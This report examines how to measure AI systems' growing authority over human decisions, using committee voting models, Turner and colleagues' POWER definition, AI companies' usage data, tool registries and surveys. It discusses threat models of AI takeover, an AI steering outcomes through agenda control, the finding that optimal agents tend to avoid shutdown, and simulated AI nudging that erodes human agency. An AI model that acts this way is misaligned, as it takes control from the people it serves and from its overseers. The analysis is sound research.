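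An AI system can have real authority over most of a committee's decisions even when every member is human. Suppose three members receive the same AI recommendation, and each follows it unless they have understood the case themselves, which happens with probability 0.1, independently of the others. At least two members understand the case only 2.8% of the time, so the recommendation is guaranteed a majority in the other 97.2% of cases. A single officer with the same habits would leave 90% of decisions to the system. Majority voting increases dependence on the system here because two members who haven't understood the case can outvote one who has.

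The result changes if one member who understands the case can prove the point to the other two. The recommendation then determines the outcome only when nobody understands the case, which happens 72.9% of the time. A committee that discusses its cases therefore keeps much more control than one that votes by email, even though both have the same minimal coalitions.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. For example, a law could require a human in every coalition that can approve an air strike. That person would have a veto, but if they had neither the time nor the information to use it, the law would protect only their formal authority.

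### The end state

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state of this process in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. If the coalition has one member, social choice theorists call that member a dictator.

The condition describes how concentrated power is, so interpreting it also requires knowing who is in the coalition. Three people who decide everything unanimously also form a single minimal coalition, with no AI involved. The words "for all choices" matter because an AI system that controls every loan at a bank doesn't control who runs the bank, and the directors can replace the system. A coalition that is decisive for every choice in a society also decides who may join it and whether to give any power back.

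In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux gave three reasons why people might not recover from this state. The AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. Lost skills and the cost of removal could be obstacles well before the formal end state. For example, a hospital might keep the right to drop a diagnostic system but have no doctors who could do its work.

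Moon and Boudreaux say their metrics apply to a wide variety of decision-making processes. The metrics are easiest to apply where written rules specify the members and the votes needed, as in a court or a company board. An economy has no such rules. No identifiable coalition decides what a country's farms will grow, for instance, so an analyst would have to invent a voting rule before applying the metrics. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux described their modelling as adding AI systems to decision-making groups, making small changes and seeing what happened. In June 2026 RAND was still developing the "agency audits" that would apply this approach to actual models.

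### Agenda control

The last of Moon and Boudreaux's pathways is agenda control, in which AI systems shape which options reach the people who choose. Suppose an AI system shortlists 5 of 100 job applicants, and a committee of three people appoints one of the five. The system has no seat on the committee, so every minimal coalition is human. But the system alone rejected the other 95 applicants, whose applications the committee never saw.

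The figure of 95 needs two qualifications. If the committee told the system to remove applicants without a nursing licence, and 95 had none, the system only carried out the committee's decision. It would have had far more say if the committee had asked for the most promising candidates and let it define "promising". The committee may also never have read those applications, even before the system was introduced. If a recruiter used to draw up the shortlist, the system has taken over the recruiter's power and the committee's is unchanged.

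Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible" because people don't know about the options they never see. How invisible it is depends on where the options come from. The 95 applicants exist whether or not the system selects them, so the employer can keep their files and an auditor could read them later. A minister who asks a chatbot for three ways to reduce traffic gets three suggestions and no record of a fourth, so an auditor would have no omitted options to count.

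Control of the agenda can even determine the result when every option reaches the committee. In a well-known example from social choice theory, three members rank plans A, B and C as follows:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

The committee prefers plan A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. If it votes on A against B and then puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins, and if it starts with A against C, B wins. An AI assistant that only set the order of the votes could therefore choose any of the three outcomes, if it knew the members' preferences and they voted sincerely. A statistic that counted removed options would not measure this influence.

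### Power as the ability to reach many goals

The shortlist count treats all 95 rejected applicants as equal, although losing some of them might cost the committee nothing. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, offer a way to measure how much a loss of options matters. They define an actor's power in a given situation as, roughly, the average value it could attain across many possible goals. In full, the definition is

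POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the actor's current situation and R is a goal, which gives every situation a value. V*(s) is the most value the actor could obtain from s onwards, with later value discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts R(s) because the actor has no control over where it starts, and the fraction at the front turns a total over time into an average per step. E is the average over a chosen distribution of goals, not the probability that a superior knows the projects.

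If the value of each possible outcome is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, an actor stuck in a single outcome has a POWER of 1/2. An actor that can choose between two permanent outcomes has a POWER of 2/3, because the higher of two such values averages 2/3. With n permanent outcomes, POWER is n/(n + 1).

By this measure, the committee's POWER is 100/101, or about 0.99, when all 100 applicants are available. If the AI system picks five without regard to what the committee wants, POWER falls to 5/6, or about 0.83. The system has settled 95% of the applications but reduced the committee's POWER by only about 16%, because the best of five random applicants is usually quite good.

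That result depends on the chosen distribution of goals. Suppose instead that only one of the 100 applicants can do the job, that each is equally likely to be the right one, and that the right one is worth 1 and the others 0. The committee's POWER then falls from 1 to 0.05, a loss of 95%. Turner and colleagues stress this sensitivity. If the only goal considered is to be in a particular dead end, that dead end has the greatest possible POWER.

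The definition also assumes that the actor finds the best plan for every goal. This assumption fails for the remote control for the universe, whose buttons are unexplained. POWER is very high because the right button could achieve almost anything, but the owner doesn't know which one to press. If the remote has 100 buttons with random values between 0 and 1, the formula gives 0.99, but an owner who presses one at random can expect only 0.5, the same as with a single button. Turner and colleagues also provide a version that relaxes the assumption of perfect planning. For people who rely on AI, a realistic version would have to reflect how well they understand what the system will do.

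*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* proves that, in many environments, most goals make it optimal for an AI agent to keep its options open and avoid shutdown. The proofs apply to environments with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand when an agent that seeks POWER tends to disempower others, so measuring an AI system's POWER alone would not show what people had lost. An analyst would have to calculate the people's own POWER, treating the AI's behaviour as part of their environment.

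*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) simulates one way people could lose agency. In the simulation, an AI system can see how much a person values each available action. It suggests the one it rates best and nudges the person slightly towards it. These small nudges lead to a loss of agency. One proposed remedy is to make AI systems estimate people's future agency and penalise choices that reduce it. Because the people are simulated, the paper shows a possible mechanism but not how strong the effect is among real users.

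Turner and colleagues illustrate POWER with small diagrams and the video game Pac-Man, where the rules fix every position and every move. To calculate the POWER of a parliament, an analyst would have to decide which situations it could bring about, which actions it could take and which goals to average over. As with the job applicants, the choice of goals alone could determine whether the parliament's loss of POWER was small or nearly total. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but only as "conceptual shorthand".

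## What AI companies' usage records show

Measuring how much authority people have handed to AI in practice requires records of what they delegate. AI companies hold the most detailed records because their computers process the requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both publish statistics from these records. To protect users' privacy, an AI model reads the conversations and answers fixed questions about each one, and the researchers see only the totals.

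### Automation and augmentation

The Anthropic Economic Index, first published in February 2025, covers people's chats with Claude on the website Claude.ai and businesses' use of Claude through an application programming interface (API). Businesses use the API to connect their own software to Claude, for instance to answer customers' billing questions.

Claude sorts each sampled conversation into one of five types. In a directive conversation, the user sets a task, such as translating a document, and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, the user sends the result back with a correction, such as a request to make an email more casual. Anthropic counts both as automation. It counts the other three types as augmentation because in them the user works through a task with Claude, learns from it, or has it check the user's own work.

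These labels record how much the user takes part in the conversation, not who makes the decisions. Someone who has Claude translate a menu has automated a task but handed over almost no decisions. If a minister discusses a bill with Claude for an hour and then adopts its proposal, the conversation would count as augmentation. The same label might apply when a user asks for advice and follows it word for word, as some people in *Who's in Charge?* appeared to do.

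In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported that 77% of business use through the API was automated, compared with about half of conversations on Claude.ai. Both figures are shares of Claude use, so they don't show that businesses had automated 77% of their work. A few percent of conversations are classified as neither automation nor augmentation. The table also includes earlier and later figures.

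| Data from | Claude.ai, automated | Claude.ai, augmented | Business API, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | – |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | still the majority |
| February 2026 | – | 53% | sharply lower |

On Claude.ai, automation rose by eight points in the seven months to August 2025, then lost half of that gain over the next three months. The share of directive conversations changed more, rising from 27% to 39% and then falling to 32%. Anthropic (2026) concluded in its January report that the underlying trend was still towards automation and that the August figure had exaggerated its speed. It suggested that new features, such as memory that lasts between conversations, had encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively.

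### Breaks in the series

The steep fall in the API column probably does not reflect a decline in automation. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also sends its requests through the API, and by February 2026 it accounted for a large share of the sampled traffic. According to the March report by Anthropic (2026), Claude Code splits a programming job into many smaller calls, which the index labels as separate tasks. PPC Land, a trade publication, attributed the fall to this classification.

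For example, suppose a sample contains 100 calls from businesses' own systems, 77 of them automated. The next sample adds 300 calls from Claude Code, and the model labels 120 of those as automated. The overall automated share would drop from 77% to 49%, even though the businesses hadn't changed what they do.

The Claude.ai figures have the reverse problem, because programmers have been moving from the chat website to more automated tools, which makes the remaining conversations look more collaborative even if nobody has changed how they work. More casual users also signed up from about February. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday during the single week that Anthropic sampled. The models people were talking to also changed, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025 to Sonnet 4 in September and Sonnet 4.5 the following January,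 according to the release notes (Anthropic, 2025).

Anthropic also has Claude rate how much autonomy users give it. Between November and February, this rating rose slightly on Claude.ai, which suggests more delegation, but the augmented share of the same conversations also rose, which suggests less.

The June 2026 report gave no overall automated share. Anthropic now samples conversations every day instead of for one week, and it combines ordinary chat with Cowork, a product for longer agentic tasks. The report rates autonomy from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Translations score low because the original text largely determines the answer, while building a website scores high because it leaves many choices open. This rating comes closer to measuring real authority than the automation label does, because it separates having Claude do a task from letting Claude decide how the result should turn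 out.

On that scale, conversations in Claude Code averaged 0.37 points more autonomy than those in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more when doing the same kind of task. For example, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so had one human prompt. Claude Code users also choose the most capable models more often, but among conversations that used Sonnet, a mid-range model, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. An index that tracked only the chat website would miss much of the growth in delegation, because people delegate more when they switch to another product.

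The kind of work businesses delegate to AI can matter more than the overall share they automate. Between August and November 2025, office and administrative tasks rose by three percentage points to 13% of API use. By February 2026, the shares of two other workflows had at least doubled in three months: sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them, and market operations, in which Claude monitors investments and proposes trades. A shift from fixing software errors to proposing trades would give AI a different kind of influence even if the automated share stayed the same.

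### How far users let agents run

The index describes single conversations and calls, so it is poorly suited to studying agents that work for an hour by themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two datasets to study agents. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API. A tool call is one action by an agent, such as running a program or sending a message. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably link the calls into whole tasks. The second dataset comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish, but it covers only one product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming.

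In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests it fell because the number of users doubled by mid-February and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

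The longest turns come from the most ambitious users, so they may show where ordinary use is heading, but they could also remain limited to a small minority. Turn length is also an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner and so appears less autonomous.

Users also changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can approve everything in advance. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to actively monitoring the agent.

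That is plausible for programmers, who can run the code and see whether it works. But an interruption rate is as ambiguous as an override rate. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in only 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user had received enough help to carry on alone. It is also impossible to tell from the logs whether anyone was watching during the 91% of turns that experienced users did not interrupt.

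Claude also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between several approaches. The user appears to be in control because they make the choice, but Claude decides which options to list. This is the kind of agenda control that Moon and Boudreaux describe, although a programmer can usually type in an option that isn't on the list.

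Across the API sample, Claude classified 80% of tool calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% as having a person involved in some way. Anthropic checked some of the ratings by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The 27% of calls without a visible person is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, unless customers review the results later in systems that Anthropic can't see. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

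Of the calls in the sample, 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure measures reversibility only in Tomašev and colleagues' narrow sense, so it doesn't show whether people could take the work back from the agents.

Counting tool calls gives long, repetitive work more weight, which helps explain why software engineering made up nearly half of the sample. If one agent edits files 199 times and another makes a single irreversible payment, 0.5% of the calls are irreversible, whatever the size of the payment. Some of the most alarming calls may also have had no real-world effect. Anthropic believes that many apparent data thefts were security tests, and it can't tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place.

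### The gap between capability and use

Anthropic argues that its models could handle more autonomy than users give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily. If better models were the only cause, turn length should have jumped with each release, so the steady growth suggests that people were also learning to trust the agent and trying harder tasks. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

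Anthropic also cites the research organisation METR, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The longest Claude Code turns at the time lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures directly, because METR measured how long a person would need, while Claude Code's logs record how long the agent ran. METR's estimate also assumes a 50% success rate. Users who would lose a day's work if the agent failed have good reason not to delegate at those odds, so caution explains part of the gap. The later comparison of Sonnet in chat and in Claude Code is stronger evidence, because the amount of delegation differed even though the model was the same.

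An overhang supports the usual view that adoption lags behind capability. It also means that delegation can rise without a new model, as users change a setting or their employer buys a different product. Capability tests alone would not show this growth in exposure, and usage data alone would not show how much further it could grow with the models already on the market.

Anthropic calls the measures in its index a "leading indicator" of AI's economic impact. They can be, because firms use AI before any effect on employment or productivity appears in national statistics. But nobody has yet shown that changes in the index come before a loss of human influence over the economy, which is different from economic impact.

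### Longer tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's figures estimate how much work people hand over at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, an agent that OpenAI released in April 2025 for programming. People now also use it for documents and data analysis. An AI model read requests from a random 0.1% of individual users who had allowed OpenAI to train on their data. It estimated how long each request would take an experienced person without AI.

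The share of these users who made at least one request for work that would take a person more than an hour rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. For tasks of more than eight hours, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) also reports that 80.6% made a request for over 30 minutes of work in May, and describes the estimates as "directional rather than exact".

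The words "at least one" matter because a person who makes more requests has more chances to make a long one. If a fraction q of all requests are long and each user makes n requests a month, then

Share of users with at least one long request = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If one request in a hundred is long, about 10% of users who make ten requests will make at least one long one. Among users who make 30 requests, 26% will, even though the typical request is the same length.

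More frequent use alone probably doesn't explain OpenAI's figures. Under the same simple assumptions, users would need to make about 2.8 times as many requests to account for the rise in one-hour tasks. That would have raised the eight-hour share from 2.1% to only about 5.7%, far short of the reported 25.6%. People therefore seem to have delegated longer tasks, if the model's time estimates are roughly right. But the users also changed, since their number grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. Longer tasks also aren't necessarily more important, since building a video game may take a person weeks while choosing which of two employees to dismiss may take ten minutes.

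These percentages apply only to people who use Codex. Fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active individual users had used it in the preceding 28 days. If a quarter of those Codex users delegated a task of more than eight hours, fewer than three in every thousand individual users did so. At organisations outside OpenAI, the share using Codex rose from just above 0% in August 2025 to around 17%, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026).

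Counting output instead of people changes the answer again. For the average engineer at these organisations, Codex produced 26.8% of the text and code they generated with OpenAI's tools. For all the engineers together, it produced 88.3%. The figures differ because many engineers didn't use Codex, which lowers the average, while those who did generated so much with it that they account for most of the total. In legal departments, the two figures were 1.9% and 17.6%. A large total can thus come from a few people delegating a great deal, which has quite different implications for human influence than everyone delegating a little.

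Which product people use is only a rough guide to how much they delegate. In one week in June, 60.3% of Codex turns used an outside tool, as did 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT, which Johnston and colleagues treat as the conversational product. They conclude that counts of users and messages may become less informative as agents spread, and suggest tracking task complexity, running time and the number of agents people run at once.

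Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reported at the start of June that more than 60% of users ran several Codex tasks simultaneously at some point in the day. Later that month, Johnston and colleagues found that roughly two thirds of users outside OpenAI had not done so even once in a week. They counted only tasks in separate threads that overlapped by more than 30 seconds, so the two figures may be based on different definitions.

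### The companies' own work

AI companies' own staff are the heaviest users. At OpenAI, Codex accounts for 99.8% of the output that employees generate with Codex and ChatGPT. On one day in June 2026, the median employee had it running for 2.5 hours. The top 1% ran several agents in parallel, for a combined total of about 71 hours or more in an average day. More than a quarter of OpenAI's users managed five or more agents at once at some point during the week.

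OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters hardly used Codex in January 2026. It accounted for about 20% of their AI output by early April, and for roughly 75% within another month. OpenAI was running an internal campaign that included training sessions, and it places no limits on its employees' use. Most organisations would move more slowly, but a department can change its habits faster than an annual survey could record. However, the change was in the balance between two AI products. The lawyers could still have decided every legal question themselves while Codex supplied 75% of their AI output.

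Google and Anthropic have also published figures on how much of their new code AI writes. A high figure doesn't necessarily mean that people have less say over what the software does, but they could gradually lose that say if the code became too long for anyone to review.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which covers more of the research process, put the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. People still supervise this work, so the index doesn't measure fully autonomous research. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the supervisors keep formal authority, and their real authority depends on how often they understand a project well enough to redirect it.

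The share rose fast, but its exact growth rate is uncertain. If it followed a logistic curve and stood at 1% in February, the rate would be about 7 a year, several times the fast rate in the lending example. If it stood at 0.1%, the rate would be about 12 a year. Anthropic used its own models to rate leadership, so a change in how the models rate it could be mistaken for a change in who leads.

### What the logs leave out

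Each AI company's records cover only its own customers. If a bank wrote its letters with Claude and assessed its loans with another provider's model, Anthropic's logs would contain only the letters. If the bank then switched providers for the letters too, Anthropic would record less delegation even though the bank was delegating as much as before. When organisations run models on their own computers, that use may not appear in any AI company's records.

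The ratings are also hard to check, because privacy rules prevent researchers from reading the conversations and correcting the model's mistakes. OpenAI tested one of its classifiers, which sorts users by the kind of work they do, on a small sample of its own employees. It recognised over 90% of the engineers as developers, but that is little evidence of how well a different classifier estimates the length of tasks for users outside the company.

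Both companies have a commercial interest in the results. Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026) described an earlier Codex report as an attempt to win back attention from Anthropic while both companies prepared to go public. Two of the academics on OpenAI's June paper worked on it as paid contractors. Commercial interest could favour higher or lower figures, because a company gains from showing that customers trust its agents with long tasks and also from showing that people remain in control of them. Anthropic has run a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of its usage data. If outsiders could also choose the questions for the regular statistics, a company would find it harder to publish only flattering results.

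Usage logs record what people do with AI, but they are weak evidence of what people could still do without it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and linked their answers to their logs. People who automated more were as likely as others to say that they learned more with AI, and more likely to say that it had made their skills more valuable. Anthropic acknowledges that these self-assessments don't rule out a loss of skill.

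The companies report automation as a share of AI use, but the risk depends on the share of all decisions that AI makes. This is the most serious limitation of their records for measuring exposure. Suppose lenders in a country make a million lending decisions a year. In the first year, AI is used in 10,000 of them and makes 7,700 by itself. In the second year, it is used in 500,000 and makes 250,000 by itself. The automated share of AI use falls from 77% to 50%, while the share of all lending decisions that AI makes by itself rises from under 1% to 25%.

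Anthropic partly addresses this with a measure called observed exposure, which compares Claude use with the tasks in each occupation. A task counts if AI could in theory do it and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Automated use gets full weight and augmented use gets half. Anthropic then averages across tasks, weighting each by its share of working time. If a task with automated use takes 40% of a job's working time and tasks with augmented use take the other 60%, the job's exposure is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

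That includes work people do without AI, but it still doesn't give the share of work that AI has taken over. Once enough people use Claude for a task, the task counts for everyone in the occupation, including those who have never used AI. Anthropic's finding that about 49% of jobs have had at least a quarter of their tasks performed with Claude has the same limitation. It shows how widely delegation has spread across kinds of work, but a job could be among the 49% even if most people who hold it still do all their work themselves.

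## What software registries and surveys show

An AI company can count only its own customers' requests. Public software registries, where developers publish tools for agents, include tools for many companies' models, and surveys can collect answers directly from firms and individuals.

An agent can send an email or move money only if it has a tool that lets it do so. Many of these tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting agents to outside software and data. An MCP server is a small program that offers any compatible agent one or more tools, such as a tool for reading a calendar or paying from a cryptocurrency wallet. Developers publish thousands of these servers openly, so researchers can count them without an AI company's permission.

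### Sorting the tools

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute analysed 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools came from 19,388 servers on GitHub and on a registry of Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers.

An AI model sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read information, for instance by searching the web. Reasoning tools help the agent plan or calculate. Action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file, someone's inbox or the course of a drone. People who sorted samples of the tools agreed with the model 81% of the time. About 51% of the published tools were for perception, 13% for reasoning and 36% for action.

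To rate how consequential the tools were, the model matched each one to a task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O\*NET surveys workers on how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation and finances. Stein treated occupations that scored above 75 out of 100 as high-stakes and those below 50 as low-stakes.

The score is assigned to the whole occupation, so a tool that files a financial manager's receipts would get the same score as one that moves the company's money. Stein found that tools in high-stakes occupations typically handled the less important parts of the job. Medical tools processed images, for example, but did not authorise prescriptions.

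Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems administration. High-stakes financial occupations had more action tools than the overall pattern predicted, but that pattern explained only about 3% of the variation between occupations, so the difference means little.

### From reading to acting

Stein reports that action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over the 16 months. Stein measured use by monthly downloads from npm and PyPI, registries from which programmers install software packages. Download figures were available for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and each download of a server counted as one use of every tool on it.

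For example, a programmer might install one server with a single tool that looks up the weather and another with four tools that take actions. The method would record five uses, 80% of them actions, even if the programmer only ever used the weather tool.

Downloads are also concentrated in a few servers, with 13 accounting for 79% of downloads on npm. The increase in action tools came mainly from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer, so the popularity of a handful of products could explain much of it. But these tools also give an agent the widest range of actions, since an agent with a browser can shop, apply for jobs and file tax returns. The action share rose even more, from 21% to 71%, among servers published by registered companies, so hobbyists alone don't explain the trend.

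Tools for software development and other IT work made up 67% of published tools and 90% of server downloads, while tools for finance and business management made up 18% and 5%. The download figures therefore mostly reflect use by programmers, who can delegate coding without losing their say over what the software does.

Servers that can execute payments are closer to the kind of delegation that matters for gradual disempowerment. *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, reports that their number rose from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later. Many handle cryptocurrency, where a payment can be impossible to reverse. Stein's paper counts 1,578 by February 2026, about 34 times the January 2025 figure. The total number of public MCP tools grew about 36-fold over the same 13 months, so the growth in payment servers isn't evidence that developers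 were turning towards finance in particular. The count also doesn't show how much money agents moved.

AI systems increasingly help write the tools that agents use. Only 6% of the servers that developers created in January 2025 showed signs of AI assistance. The UK AI Security Institute puts the figure at 55% a year later, and Stein puts it at 62% for February 2026. If this continues, programmers' time will no longer limit how many tools agents have.

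Stein detected the assistance from traces in a project's first month, such as a line naming a coding agent as co-author. Coding agents add such lines automatically, but code pasted from a chat window leaves no trace. A programmer who switched from ChatGPT's website to Claude Code would therefore look like a new user of AI, so part of the rise may come from assistance becoming easier to detect. The method also misses much of the assistance. In a check of 197 projects, a commercial detector classified the documentation of 85 as AI-written, but Stein's method had found signs of AI in only 24 of those. Neither method shows whether a person or an AI system decided what the tool should do.

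### From a published tool to a delegated decision

Before a published payment tool can lead to a delegated payment, someone must install it, connect it to an agent and give it access to an account. The user must also allow the agent to pay without asking, and the agent must then use the tool. Stein notes that an agent's autonomy depends on how people configure it, not on which tools it has. Two firms could install the same payment tool, and one might require a person to approve every invoice while the other lets the agent pay anything below $10,000.

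In *MCP-Eco*, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that people had connected servers to agents. They collected 78,302 candidate servers, a looser count than Stein's because it can include false positives. They also checked 16,165 public software projects for configuration files that named a server. They found 9,200 entries and matched 5,975 of them to a server, which gave 5,138 distinct project-server pairs. At most 5,138 servers, or under 7% of the candidates, therefore had a matched connection to any of these projects.

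The true share could be much higher, because companies keep most of their configuration files private and the search covered only 12 standard file locations. But Tounoussi and colleagues point out that an entry records only that someone configured a connection, which the agent may never have used.

Downloads are also a poor guide to how often agents use a tool. If a test machine reinstalls a server every night, it adds about 30 downloads a month, even if no agent calls it. A company that downloads the server once and distributes its own copy to 1,000 employees adds only one download. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out, not what organisations rely on.

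Some delegation never appears in these counts. An agent that controls a browser can pay through a bank's ordinary website, without a payment server. Developers can also give agents "skills", folders of instructions and scripts that agents read directly. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined eleven coding agents and found that nine supported skills and eight supported MCP. Stein expects tool counts to become less informative about particular industries as general-purpose tools spread, and to stop being useful if agents build their own tools as needed. The number of published tools could then fall even if people were delegating more to agents.

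The main advantage of registries is that they can give early warning. In December 2024, a developer published an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar. Anthropic added a calendar tool to Claude.ai the following April, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August, so the registry was four to eight months ahead of the mass-market products. However, this is a single example of a tool that caught on. Measuring how reliable the warning is would also require counting the registry tools that did not catch on.

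Stein recommends scanning registries first, then using interviews and usage data once an important use has emerged. The AI Security Institute has tried this approach with the Bank of England, which wants to know how agents might affect payments and financial stability.

### Whether surveys ask about use or authority

A survey can simply ask people what they let AI decide. Most surveys of AI adoption instead ask whether people use it.

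The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million businesses, which represent all employers outside farming. Each business answers once every 12 weeks for a year. The Bureau has no AI products or advice to sell. Until October 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November it changed the wording to "any of its business functions". TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that the change almost doubled the share of firms saying yes. A bakery that used AI only for its accounts might have answered no in October and yes in November. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes most of the disagreement between adoption surveys to such differences in measurement.

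With the new wording, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that 17% to 20% of firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. The share reached 22% in July, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

In these percentages, a three-person plumbing business counts as much as a supermarket chain. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses a special supplement to the survey, found that 18% of firms used AI but that those firms employed 32% of workers. The 32% can include workers who don't use AI, because a firm can answer yes if a single department uses it.

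Answers to the Census question also don't distinguish a bank that uses AI to draft letters from one that uses it to grant loans. The Bureau plans to add three AI questions to its regular questionnaire, according to Learn Laws' summary of the official notice, *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026). They cover the use of generative AI, AI's effect on the total number of employees and its effect on new employees. None covers whether AI has the authority to make decisions, though some financial regulators ask banks about automated decisions.

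The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, and the answers have recently been accurate. Around 9% of firms planned to use it at the start of 2025, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that actual use matched this by the end of June. The following winter, firms' answers implied that use would reach 22% within six months, which was about right. Earlier expectations had sometimes been too high and sometimes too low.

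Expectations about jobs have been much less reliable. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce over the next year. A year later, only 14% reported that it had. Firms may be better at predicting whether they will buy a tool than how it will affect the size of their workforce, which is a reason to be cautious about using their plans as an early measure of lost influence.

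*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey that comes closer to measuring delegation because it covers agents. The survey defines an agent as an AI system that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by itself, with effects in the real world. Respondents said how far their organisation had got with agents in each business function, from no use through experiments and pilots to "scaling". Of organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

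Counting every company that scales agents in "at least one" function again makes their use look widespread. Across all respondents, no more than 12% were scaling agents in any single function, and in manufacturing the figure was 3%. The definition also describes what the agents can do, not what the company lets them do. A firm could count as scaling agents if they prepare thousands of refunds for employees to approve. McKinsey separately asked whether organisations had determined when AI output needs human checking. A company that has every decision checked could answer yes, and so could one that has decided to check almost none.

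McKinsey's survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. About 72% of the respondents who described their own use of AI were senior managers or top executives, who may know more about their company's AI strategy than about what its agents do each day. The sample also looks very different from the Census Bureau's. Nearly nine in ten McKinsey respondents said their organisation regularly used AI, and 22% of the smaller organisations were scaling agents. In the Census Bureau's survey, 22% of all US firms used any AI. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it gains if executives believe their competitors are ahead.

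EY, an accounting and consulting firm, asked individuals more directly about handing over decisions. *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026) reports that 16% of respondents had used AI that acted on their behalf without human intervention in the previous six months. The survey's press release, *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical as adoption grows* (2026), reports that 84% had used AI in some way, about five times the share that had let it act for them.

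| Survey | What it asks about | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | Any use of AI by the business in the past two weeks | US employers outside farming | 17% to 20%, December 2025 to May 2026 |
| McKinsey (Tinkoff and colleagues) | Progress with AI agents in each business function | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Scaling agents: 40% of large organisations, 22% of smaller ones |
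| EY | Personal use of AI that acts without human intervention, past six months | 18,152 people in 23 markets | 16% |

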